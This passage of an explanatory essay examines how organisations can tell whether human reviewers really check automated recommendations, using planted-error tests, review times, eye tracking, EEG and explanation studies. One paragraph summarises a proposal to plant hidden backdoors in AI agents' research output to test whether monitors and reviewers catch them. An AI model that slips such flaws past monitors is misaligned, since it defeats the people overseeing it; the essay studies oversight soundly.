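A diligent novice would fail a planted-error test. To tell lack of skill from lack of engagement, the office needs to know whether the reviewer can find this kind of error when looking for it.

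US airports collect both kinds of evidence. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) plants errors during ordinary work using software called Threat Image Projection. The software adds fictional guns and explosives to X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and screeners are supposed to spot them. Managers check the results every month and send screeners who score below a secret target for more training. Screeners also take an annual X-ray test away from the checkpoint.

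A screener who finds guns in the annual test but misses similar ones at the checkpoint has the skill and isn't applying it there. If the screener misses them in both places, more training is a better remedy than a warning about attention. The comparison works only if the two tests use equally difficult images. Even then, a gap between the scores may come from noise and queues at the checkpoint rather than the screener's willingness to think.

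Equipment can also cause a miss. The TSA also runs covert tests in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint, and GAO notes that some fail because the equipment does not detect the item. Similarly, a reviewer in the benefits office cannot catch a misread payslip if the software doesn't display the payslip.

Rarity alone also causes misses. Researchers on visual search call this the **low-prevalence effect**: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that they stop searching sooner, and another is that they raise their criterion. Raising it can be reasonable. If a share *e* of flags is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the criterion that produces the most correct decisions is:

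best *c* = ln[(1 − *e*) / *e*] / d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.64, the best criterion is 0 when half of the flags are wrong, and the reviewer catches about 79% of the errors. When 5% are wrong, the best criterion rises to 1.79 and the reviewer catches only about 17%, but may still be thinking hard about every claim. If the reviewer considered a wrong refusal worse than a wrong payment, the best criterion would be lower and the hit rate higher.

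The low-prevalence effect also limits what an office can conclude from its own test. Adding 50 planted errors to 1,000 flags raises the share of wrong flags from 5% to about 9.5%, and reviewers who notice the increase may object more often, so the test may overstate everyday detection. A training exercise in which half of the cases are wrong would probably overstate it by much more.

Finally, some people accept first and check later. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a code-completion tool that suggests one line at a time, with some lines deliberately wrong. For example, a student who needs to increase a counter might see a line that decreases it. The study calls these wrong lines attention checks, and a student who accepts one fails the check. The 55 students came from an introductory programming course and did not know about the checks.

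Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted lines quickly and then ran the program to see whether it worked. These students failed the check but may have found the mistake a minute later. A benefits reviewer has no similar way to catch a mistake once the refusal letter has gone out, so a missed error there is stronger evidence of low engagement.

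### Catches that needed little thought

In the code-completion study, a student could pass a check by ignoring the suggestion and continuing to type, so a student who never looked at any suggestion would pass every check. The students ignored an average of 36 suggestions each, and the tool could not detect which of these they had read.

The more often students accepted suggestions with the Tab key, the more checks they failed, with a rank correlation of 0.73. One would expect this pattern if students differed mainly in criterion, because those who accept nearly everything also accept the planted lines. Hutchison and colleagues did not calculate d′, which would be difficult from their data because a student who rejects a good suggestion may just have another line in mind already.

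They also found that the number of failed checks correlated only weakly with performance on the programming task (−0.17). They conclude that the failure rate does not represent critical engagement, although it suggests potential misuse. The weak correlation is not strong evidence for that conclusion, because a student can score well on the task by accepting good lines without thinking about them. A better reason to doubt the measure is that some students passed the checks by ignoring suggestions.

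Catching a planted error may only show that the error was obvious. A reviewer can override a refusal based on an income of £900,000 a month without reading the file. To avoid this, the office can plant errors that only the relevant evidence reveals. If the planted errors differ from the clean cases only in the words "arrears, one-off" on the payslip, a reviewer who reliably tells them apart must have used those words. The office should also check that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones, for example by reusing mistakes found on appeal.

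Reviewers may also know that a test is under way. In 2015 a contractor repeated the covert tests that TSA staff had been running at their own airports, and screeners did worse. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* reports that the TSA concluded its earlier results had probably overstated screeners' performance, partly because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. GAO later found that the test coordinator was sometimes at the checkpoint during a test, which may have warned the screeners.

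In its new rules, the TSA told airports to vary the times of their tests and not to recruit testers from the airport being tested. A separate TSA inspection team tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves the airport, because it can't reliably stop screeners from telling others about the tests.

An office could instead keep planting errors indefinitely and tell its staff that it does. Reviewers who stay alert because any flag might be a test are also alert on real claims, and the TSA uses Threat Image Projection partly to keep screeners attentive. The results would then show how reviewers work under constant testing, and might no longer hold if the office stopped planting errors.

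The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody planted, and this is the hardest limit to remove. A reviewer who has learned to look for back payments may never notice that the system has applied last year's housing rules. Airport security tests have had the same problem. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through its expedited screening lanes, but GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios in the agency's covert tests for fiscal year 2017 used such a lane. Choosing and rotating the planted errors according to known risks would help, but the test would still leave out errors that nobody has thought of.

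### Testing whole organisations

Two proposals from 2026 would use planted errors to test organisations as well as individuals. Gan and Gan want organisations to measure their **verification capacity**, which is their staff's ability to detect a specified error when the usual automated checker is unavailable. An organisation would choose a target and convert it into a required d′. For example, catching 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 2.93, above the 1.64 in the worked example.

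Testing the same people with and without the checker would also show what they contribute while it is working. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add up. Suppose the staff have a d′ of 1.64 without help and the checker alone has a d′ of 2.5. The squares, 2.71 and 6.25, sum to 8.96. Staff who combined the two sources well would therefore have a d′ of 2.99 and catch 91% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. If they caught only 80% at that rate, they would be doing no better than the checker alone.

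Such a shortfall is about as close as a planted-error test comes to measuring automation bias, but it can have other causes. The staff and the checker may rely on the same evidence, in which case combining their judgments adds less information. Part of the shortfall can also arise because the checker gives only a pass or fail, which tells the staff less than a graded score would.

Gan and Gan recommend testing people without the checker because a better checker can leave them with less practice. In their simulation, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not measurements of real organisations. They suggest borrowing from the rules for US nuclear reactor operators by requiring a minimum amount of unaided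 checking, regular unaided tests, and supervised work for reviewers who fall below the minimum.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a test of **end-to-end detection** for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and measure the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The report estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what these agents do, so testing only the cases that reach a reviewer would leave out most of the risk. It cites as precedents airport screening and the rule that US clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those of real patients, without being told the test samples' known results.

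An end-to-end rate measures the performance of the whole organisation. If the monitors catch 90% of planted flaws and the human reviewers catch none of the rest, the rate is still 90%. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly interested in the human reviewers, and report that no company has published a comparable test of them. To learn anything about the reviewers' engagement, a company would have to report their hits and false alarms separately.

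Their report also suggests planting flawed proposals among the major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and measuring the share that the decision-makers override. A low share would suggest rubber-stamping. But an executive who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score, so this test needs clean cases too. Collecting enough data would also be very difficult, because a company that makes a dozen such decisions a year cannot add 20 flawed proposals unnoticed. Even 20 would leave an interval as wide as the one for the reviewer who caught 6.

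## Time, checking behaviour and bodily signals

An office needs hundreds of planted errors to learn much about one reviewer, but for every review its software can record when the reviewer opened the file, which documents they looked at and when they clicked "confirm". Laboratories also use cameras to track eye movements and sensors to measure the heartbeat or the brain's electrical activity. An office could collect all of these data on ordinary claims without knowing which flags are wrong.

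### Time per case

A very short review time can rule out engagement. Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading-speed studies put silent reading of English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, a file with ten pages of 300 words each takes nearly 13 minutes to read. Someone who confirms a flag two seconds after opening the file hasn't read it, because two seconds is enough for only about eight words.

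The minimum plausible time depends on how much evidence the reviewer needed, which may be much less than the whole file. The expert who saw in four seconds that the system had double-counted a child's allowance had read only a few figures. An office could set a reasonable minimum by timing its best assessors as they look for a particular kind of error as fast as they can. A reviewer who takes far less time than that on most claims is probably not looking for the error.

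Long times are much harder to interpret. A file may stay open for twenty minutes because the reviewer is studying it, but also because they are confused, the phone rang or the software froze. A reviewer may also spend twenty minutes assembling grounds for a refusal they have already decided on. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

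The best-known dispute over review time concerns Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of the company's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system. The software checks the procedure on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, a company doctor signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, about the time it takes to read five words. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

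Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has had the treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. Its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), but gave no figure of their own. They said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

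The number of denials limits how long a doctor could have spent on each claim, regardless of the disputed average. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to a company scorecard that ProPublica obtained. Those months had 41 weekdays, so a doctor who worked eight hours each weekday and did nothing else would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the scorecard.

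Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the doctor was supposed to check. Comparing two codes with a list might take a few seconds, but the software had just done that. Judging whether a particular patient needed a test requires the medical record, which former employees said the doctors did not see. One of the denied claims was for a vitamin D test. After the patient appealed, an independent doctor read his record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

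Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The patients alleged that their plans reserved decisions on medical necessity for a medical director. The judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the allegations, if true, could support a case, so he did not decide how long the doctors spent reviewing cases.

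By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. On 30 October they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The timetable both sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the class and the plaintiffs until 15 March to reply. The accuracy of the 1.2-second figure therefore still has to be settled by evidence.

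Review times also reflect what an employer rewards. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that Cigna tracks every minute its doctors spend on these decisions. Debby Day, a former medical director, said her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. She had been catching errors in files prepared by nurses, including one that listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. A doctor under that kind of pressure may review cases quickly without having chosen to stop thinking. Requiring a minimum time would not ensure careful review either, because a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else.

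### Drift-diffusion models

Psychologists have a way to get more out of response times, at least for quick decisions. The **drift-diffusion model**, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978, treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total moves up and down until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person then gives the answer that belongs to that threshold. For the benefits office, the two answers would be "accept" and "override". In each short interval of time, d*t*, the total *X* changes by:

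d*X* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

The **drift rate**, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the correct answer, so it represents the quality of the evidence the person extracts. The term d*W* is random noise, and *s* is its size, which analysts usually set to 1 to fix the scale. Caution is the distance between the thresholds, *a*. Bias is a starting point closer to one threshold than to the other. The response time is the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach a threshold, plus a constant for seeing the screen and pressing the button.

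If the total starts halfway between the thresholds and *s* is 1, two formulas follow:

share of correct decisions = 1 / (1 + e^(−*av*))

average decision time = (*a* / 2*v*) × tanh(*av* / 2)

Here tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. When the drift rate is zero, the second formula approaches *a*²/4. Suppose that reviewers see a one-line summary of each claim and decide almost at once:

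| Reviewer | Caution (*a*) | Evidence quality (*v*) | Correct decisions | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, good evidence | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Hasty, good evidence | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| Cautious, weak evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Cautious, no useful evidence | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |

The slowest reviewer is guessing. The hasty reviewer and the cautious one with weak evidence are equally accurate, but their times show that the hasty one needs to slow down and the cautious one needs a better summary or more training.

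Suppose the cautious reviewer with good evidence is also biased, starting three-quarters of the way from "override" to "accept" because the system has already recommended refusal. This reviewer would catch 64% of wrong flags instead of 88%, and would override 3% of right flags instead of 12%. In signal detection theory, this would look like a higher criterion. Response times would also show quick acceptances and slow overrides, as expected when the reviewer starts close to acceptance.

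A reviewer can also be biased by giving more weight to evidence that supports the flag, which changes the drift rate in the model. A head start mostly affects quick decisions, because there is little time for evidence to overcome it, whereas skewed weighting also affects slow ones. Automation bias could take either form, and researchers could not tell which from average decision times alone.

Analysts estimate these quantities by fitting the model to the full spread of response times for both answers. They need many decisions from each person, including some mistakes, and must know which flags were wrong. An office would therefore still depend on planted errors or on claims already decided from scratch by experienced assessors.

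The model also assumes that a person draws on one continuous stream of evidence, and the standard version keeps the quality of that evidence and the thresholds constant throughout the decision. These assumptions are reasonable for a judgement that takes about a second, such as whether an alert looks genuine, but not for someone who reads a payslip and then looks up a housing rule. That reviewer may learn nothing for three minutes and then decide on noticing the words "arrears, one-off". Analysts also often remove very fast clicks before fitting the model because they assume the person wasn't really deciding, but those clicks may be the most important ones in the data for the benefits office.

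### Whether the reviewer looked at the right evidence

For longer reviews, an analyst can compare the information a reviewer opened with the information a competent check requires. Researchers call this **information sampling**. It centers on diagnostic evidence, which is information that would look different if the recommendation were wrong.

Suppose the system flags a claim because the household's income is too high. Experienced assessors might agree that a competent check involves the payslip, the bank statement and the rule on back payments. One reviewer opens the payslip and a twelve-page housing history, and takes eight minutes. Another opens all three required items and takes two minutes. The first reviewer scores one out of three and the second scores three, although ranking them by time would reverse their order.

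Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this method in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), an experiment in which 24 people supervised a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could call up the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. The researchers measured complacency as how far the information participants called up fell short of what full verification required.

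Participants checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid tended to be highly complacent. But some participants who checked incompletely were not misled, so incomplete checking allowed this mistake but did not always lead to it. Participants who had seen the aid occasionally fail during training checked more thoroughly. Much of this would not have shown up in an outcome score, because the aid so rarely gave a wrong diagnosis.

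*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports later experiments in which people came to follow wrong advice in three ways. Some had not looked at all the relevant information, and sampling scores identify only this group. Others had seen information that contradicted the aid but discounted it, as when the benefits reviewer decides that the payslip must be out of date. A third group had called up the contradictory information without taking it in.

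A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, but it can also have innocent explanations. A reviewer may have read about the failed payroll feed that morning and have no need to open the notice again, or the decisive figure may be visible on the main screen without a click. A reviewer who knows that the office counts opened documents can also raise the score by opening them all without reading them.

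The list of required evidence also has to include evidence relevant to the error, but like a set of planted errors, it covers only the mistakes that somebody thought of.

### Looks Fine to Me

In an October 2026 experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues followed this process from checking to repairing an error. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, so it passed the check without meeting the requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

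One task asked for code that added up a member's charges. The planted defect made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

Participants in the study resolved the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. The researchers examined the participants' messages, tests and edits to see how far each attempt got.

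| Stage reached | Tasks | Why some went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Silent-defect task | 71 | 6 relied on the mandatory automatic check |
| Any extra check | 65 | 23 made only generic checks |
| Task-relevant check | 40 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not recognise what it meant |
| Defect recognised | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Defect resolved on this path | 26 | |

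Participants resolved two more defects without a task-relevant check, at least one of them by inspecting and editing the code directly. That brings the total to 28.

Counting extra checks would suggest that participants oversaw the agent in 92% of these tasks. Of the 43 failures, 23 involved a generic check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. Another ten involved a relevant check that either tested for a different risk or produced a revealing result that the participant misread. Only six failures came from making no extra checks.

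The number of checks also did not reflect participants' improvement during the session. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91%), but resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They seem to have become better at targeting their checks and interpreting the results, although practice may have contributed as much as seeing how they had done on the first three tasks.

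**Time.** Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. The extra time may have gone to repair rather than checking, because someone who finds a defect must then correct it and test the correction, and the study timed the whole task without separating the two. If every participant checked for 5.8 minutes and a successful repair took another five, the averages would match those observed. The time between receiving the code and first recognising the defect would be a fairer measure of checking.

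**Typing pauses.** On resolved tasks, participants spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on unresolved tasks. Repair doesn't explain this difference as easily, since editing code usually involves typing. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants were reading or thinking during the pauses. Testing 21 keyboard and cursor measures increased the risk of a chance finding, but this difference was large, and its p-value of less than 0.001 survives a strict correction for 21 tests. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not distinguish resolved from unresolved tasks. Participants may have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent, and outside a laboratory a pause could equally be a break from work.

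**Confidence and thoroughness.** In 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower than on resolved tasks. Thoroughness ratings were more useful for comparing the same participant's work on different tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it. The ratings did not work for comparing different participants, because those who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily spend longer or run more tests.

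Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured heart activity and breathing. The gaze results were inconsistent. No watch measure reliably distinguished resolved from unresolved defects, or defective code from correct code. Signs of bodily arousal declined gradually over the session, probably because participants got used to the laboratory. The glasses also recorded a pulse signal, but it was too noisy to use.

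The share of silent defects that programmers resolved also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The path in the table therefore measures competence as well as effort.

A visible failure may have briefly made people more alert. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

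They also point out that short tasks with planted defects do not reproduce the scale or uncertainty of real software development. Participants resolved the hardest defect 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time, so the overall rate of 39% applies only to this selection of defects. Sorting the checks required judgement, and a second researcher who independently coded about a quarter of the data agreed with the first 75% of the time. The researchers regard their logs as evidence of observable oversight, not of what participants were thinking.

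### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records fixations, where the eyes come to rest, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. It can fill a gap in the document log. If a reviewer opens the payslip but never looks near "arrears, one-off", they almost certainly haven't read those words.

Looking at something does not guarantee noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty radiologists failed to report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. They were searching hard for something else. A benefits reviewer searching for undeclared savings could likewise look straight at the word "arrears" and not notice it.

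Where people look on the screen also matters. Cao and Huang, in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that people who spent a larger share of their looking time on an AI's suggestion also agreed with it more often. Total time spent looking at the screen would combine this with time spent on independent evidence, although the two mean quite different things.

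General measures of eye movement don't require deciding which parts of the screen matter, but the coding experiment gives little reason to rely on them. When Dissanayake and colleagues pooled all participants, resolved tasks had fewer fixations per minute than unresolved ones (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other averaged about seven more fixations per minute on the task they resolved. Both results can be true if people who catch more defects also tend to fixate less often in general, because the pooled figures then partly compare different types of people. A manager who took a low fixation rate as a sign of careful checking would, on average, be misled about those 16 people.

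### Pupil size and heart rate

Pupils widen slightly during mental effort, such as when people try to remember a longer string of digits. The effect is well established in laboratories, but it is usually less than half a millimetre, while going from bright light to darkness can widen the pupil by several millimetres. When a benefits reviewer switches from a dark menu to a white page, the pupil shrinks just as the reading begins. Fatigue, excitement and medication also affect pupil size, and the camera's estimate can change as the eyes turn.

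Pupil size also changes with light, so laboratories keep the brightness constant and compare the pupil with its size just before each stimulus. This is hard to do in an office with windows and real documents. Even a clean measurement would reflect effort of any kind, including the effort of thinking up reasons to refuse a claim.

Heart measures have a similar problem and are less closely tied to particular moments. Heart rate and the variation between beats can change with mental workload, but also with posture, breathing, speech and caffeine. The coding experiment averaged these measures over whole tasks. Ten seconds of suspicion in a ten-minute task would hardly change the average, so the lack of a difference there doesn't rule out that the heart responds to such moments.

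### EEG

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Analysts divide the signal into frequency bands, including theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). Theta activity over the front of the head often increases when people hold more in mind, and alpha activity towards the back often decreases.

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) even proposed an "engagement index" for people working with automation:

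engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

They used such indices to decide when a task should switch between manual and automatic control. But engagement in their sense was closer to alertness than to the judgement the benefits office needs from its reviewers. An alert reviewer could have a high index while polishing a refusal letter, without having considered whether the refusal is right.

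Blinks, jaw movements and tense muscles also produce electrical signals, often much stronger than those from the brain. Analysts can remove some of this interference, but this is harder when people talk, type and turn their heads than when they sit still in a laboratory. Drowsiness can also increase theta activity, as a demanding memory task does.

A recent study of generative AI shows how difficult the results are to interpret. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded EEG from 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the scalp vary together. But composing a paragraph and prompting a chatbot are different activities, so one would expect different signals. The comparison also doesn't show which members of the ChatGPT group checked the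 generated text, or whether they would have noticed a mistake.

### Personal baselines

People differ so much in their typical pupil size, heart rate and brain activity that a single threshold for everyone would mostly sort individuals by their physiology. A common correction is to compare each reading with the same person's usual values:

standardised reading = (current reading − personal average) / personal standard deviation

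Suppose two reviewers both have a pupil size of 3.4 mm while they read a claim. The first reviewer's pupil size averages 3.2 mm with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, so the reading is two standard deviations above that reviewer's average. The second reviewer's averages 3.6 mm with the same standard deviation, so the same reading is two standard deviations below average. Applying a single threshold of 3.3 mm to both would classify both as making an effort.

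The baseline has to come from similar conditions, because a value recorded on a bright morning won't suit a dark afternoon. It may also need updating within a session. If arousal falls steadily over the day, as it did in the coding experiment, a reviewer will seem less engaged by the last claims than by the first, even if their checking hasn't changed. Dissanayake and colleagues call for models fitted to each person and aligned with particular events, such as the appearance of a revealing test result. They would validate these models against independent coding of what people did, because sensor data alone can't prove that a person was checking.

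A personal baseline measures departures from a person's own habits. If a reviewer has never seriously checked a claim, their baseline would be made up entirely of unchecked claims, and confirming flags without checking them would register as normal. Some engineers hope to solve these problems by combining several sensors, but the extra sensors would share this weakness.

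## How reviewers use the system's explanations

A reviewer can open the system's explanation of why it flagged a claim. In the benefits office, this might be a line beside the flag that reads "Refuse: household income £2,900 a month, limit £2,100." Designers add these explanations so that reviewers can tell when the system is wrong, and an office may assume that a reviewer who has read one has thought about the claim.

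A reviewer's use of an explanation involves four separate events: the system displays the explanation, the reviewer opens or reads it, the reviewer understands it, and it changes the reviewer's judgement for a good reason. The field's vocabulary makes these events easy to confuse. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use "explainability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably.

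### From display to a changed decision

The display of an explanation is the easiest event to record and the least informative. If the software puts a reason beside every flag, the log will show 1,000 explanations displayed for 1,000 flags, even if nobody read any of them.

If reviewers have to click a button to see the explanation, the office can count clicks and measure **dwell time**, the length of time the explanation panel stays open. These indicators have the same limits as the document logs, because an open panel may go unread and a reviewer who has already found the error elsewhere doesn't need it. Even skilled people often make little use of explanations. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes a study in which expert board gamers had an AI assistant. Many did not really engage with its recommendations, and adding explanations didn't help because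 the players typically ignored those too.

The usual test of whether a reviewer understands the system is to have them predict its recommendations on new claims, with its output hidden. The score should be compared with a baseline, because if the system flags one claim in ten, a reviewer who always answers "no flag" will be right 90% of the time. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the reviewer can spot errors. Someone who has learned that the system counts any large payment as a monthly wage can predict the mistakes this causes, but may think the rule is correct. A reviewer who knows benefits law but not how the system works might predict badly and still catch those mistakes.

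The office can test whether explanations improve decisions by showing them on a random half of claims and comparing acceptance rates separately for right and wrong flags. Suppose reviewers without explanations accept 95% of right flags and 60% of wrong ones. If reviewers with explanations accept 97% and 45%, the explanations have helped. If they accept 99% and 80%, the explanations have mostly made them more likely to accept any flag, right or wrong. When 95% of flags are right, as in the benefits office, the overall acceptance rate rises from about 93% to 94% in the first case and to 98% in the second, so the office cannot tell from a rise alone whether the explanations helped.

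Even the split figures can mislead about the reason for a change. For example, the software might write longer explanations for complicated claims and also be wrong about those claims more often. A reviewer could then seem to use explanations well by rejecting every flag with a long explanation, without reading any of them. Comparing real explanations with empty ones of the same length would help check for this. Miller cites research in which people felt they understood an explanation that contained no useful information, so some of an explanation's effect may not depend on its content.

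An explanation can also be clear and faithful to the system without being evidence of whether a flag is right. The line about £2,900 would read the same if most of that sum were a back payment. A reviewer could understand it and use it to predict the system's next ten flags, yet know nothing more about whether this one is wrong. Miller objects more broadly that such explanations present a case for the recommendation and against the alternatives. Explanations tend to be more useful when they make checking easier, for example by showing the payslip line the system took the figure from.

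### Agreement after a written rationale

If reviewers agree with a system more often once it gives reasons, the reasons may have been good and the reviewers may have weighed them. The reviewers may also have been swayed by good writing, or have used the reasons to justify a decision they were unsure about.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard Business School working paper, illustrates the difficulty with a field experiment. It studied the first round of a competition for global health ventures, in which the organiser, MIT Solve, needed to decide which of 48 entries met a minimum standard. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Each was randomly assigned to work under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

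Evaluators who saw an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without AI help. Adding the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern checkable facts. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

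So the rationale had its effect where evaluators had the least to check it against. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produces both its verdict and its reasons by generating probable text, and they call the reasons plausible narratives, not an account of how the model reached its verdict. Even an evaluator who fully understood the rationale would not have learned why the model failed the entry.

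The researchers also tracked mouse clicks as a sign of engagement. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale. Looking closely may have led them to disagree. But Lane and colleagues also suggest that evaluators who already disagreed may have been gathering material to justify an override. Researchers cannot tell from the number of clicks alone whether the disagreement came before or after the clicking.

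The 12-point rise alone does not show whether decisions got better. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that evaluators given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, outperformed those without AI help, but that adding rationales did not further improve the quality of decisions. According to a trade-press account, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, rationales made evaluators particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, including for entries that an independent expert panel would have put through. If the panel was right, at least some of the extra agreement was overreliance. This is worrying for the benefits office, where every flag is a recommendation to refuse.

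### Cognitive forcing

If people don't engage with explanations on their own, designers can try to make them do so through **cognitive forcing**, which interrupts a quick decision at the moment someone makes it. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

The study that brought the idea to AI advice is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions, where it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence. The forcing designs worked in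 three ways:

- The participant had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- The participant had to decide alone before seeing the suggestion, and could then revise the decision.
- The participant had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table pools them. It covers the first half of the task, picking the ingredient to remove.

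| Help available | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Followed the AI, AI wrong | Right ingredient, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate explanation | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but participants given a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, participants followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

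Forcing didn't improve accuracy over all questions either. The AI was wrong on one question in four, so we can infer from the averages that forcing lowered accuracy on the questions where the AI was right from about 72% to about 67%. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from people rejecting the AI's suggestions more readily, whether right or wrong, which signal detection theory calls a change of criterion.

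The more participants trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The benefit of forcing depended partly on **need for cognition**, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among those low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

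Forcing also makes engagement harder to measure, because it produces some of the usual indicators whether or not reviewers are engaged. A 30-second wait makes every review last at least 30 seconds. If reviewers must click to open the explanation before continuing, everyone clicks. Requiring an initial verdict is more useful because it supplies the data needed to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

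### Later trials of forcing

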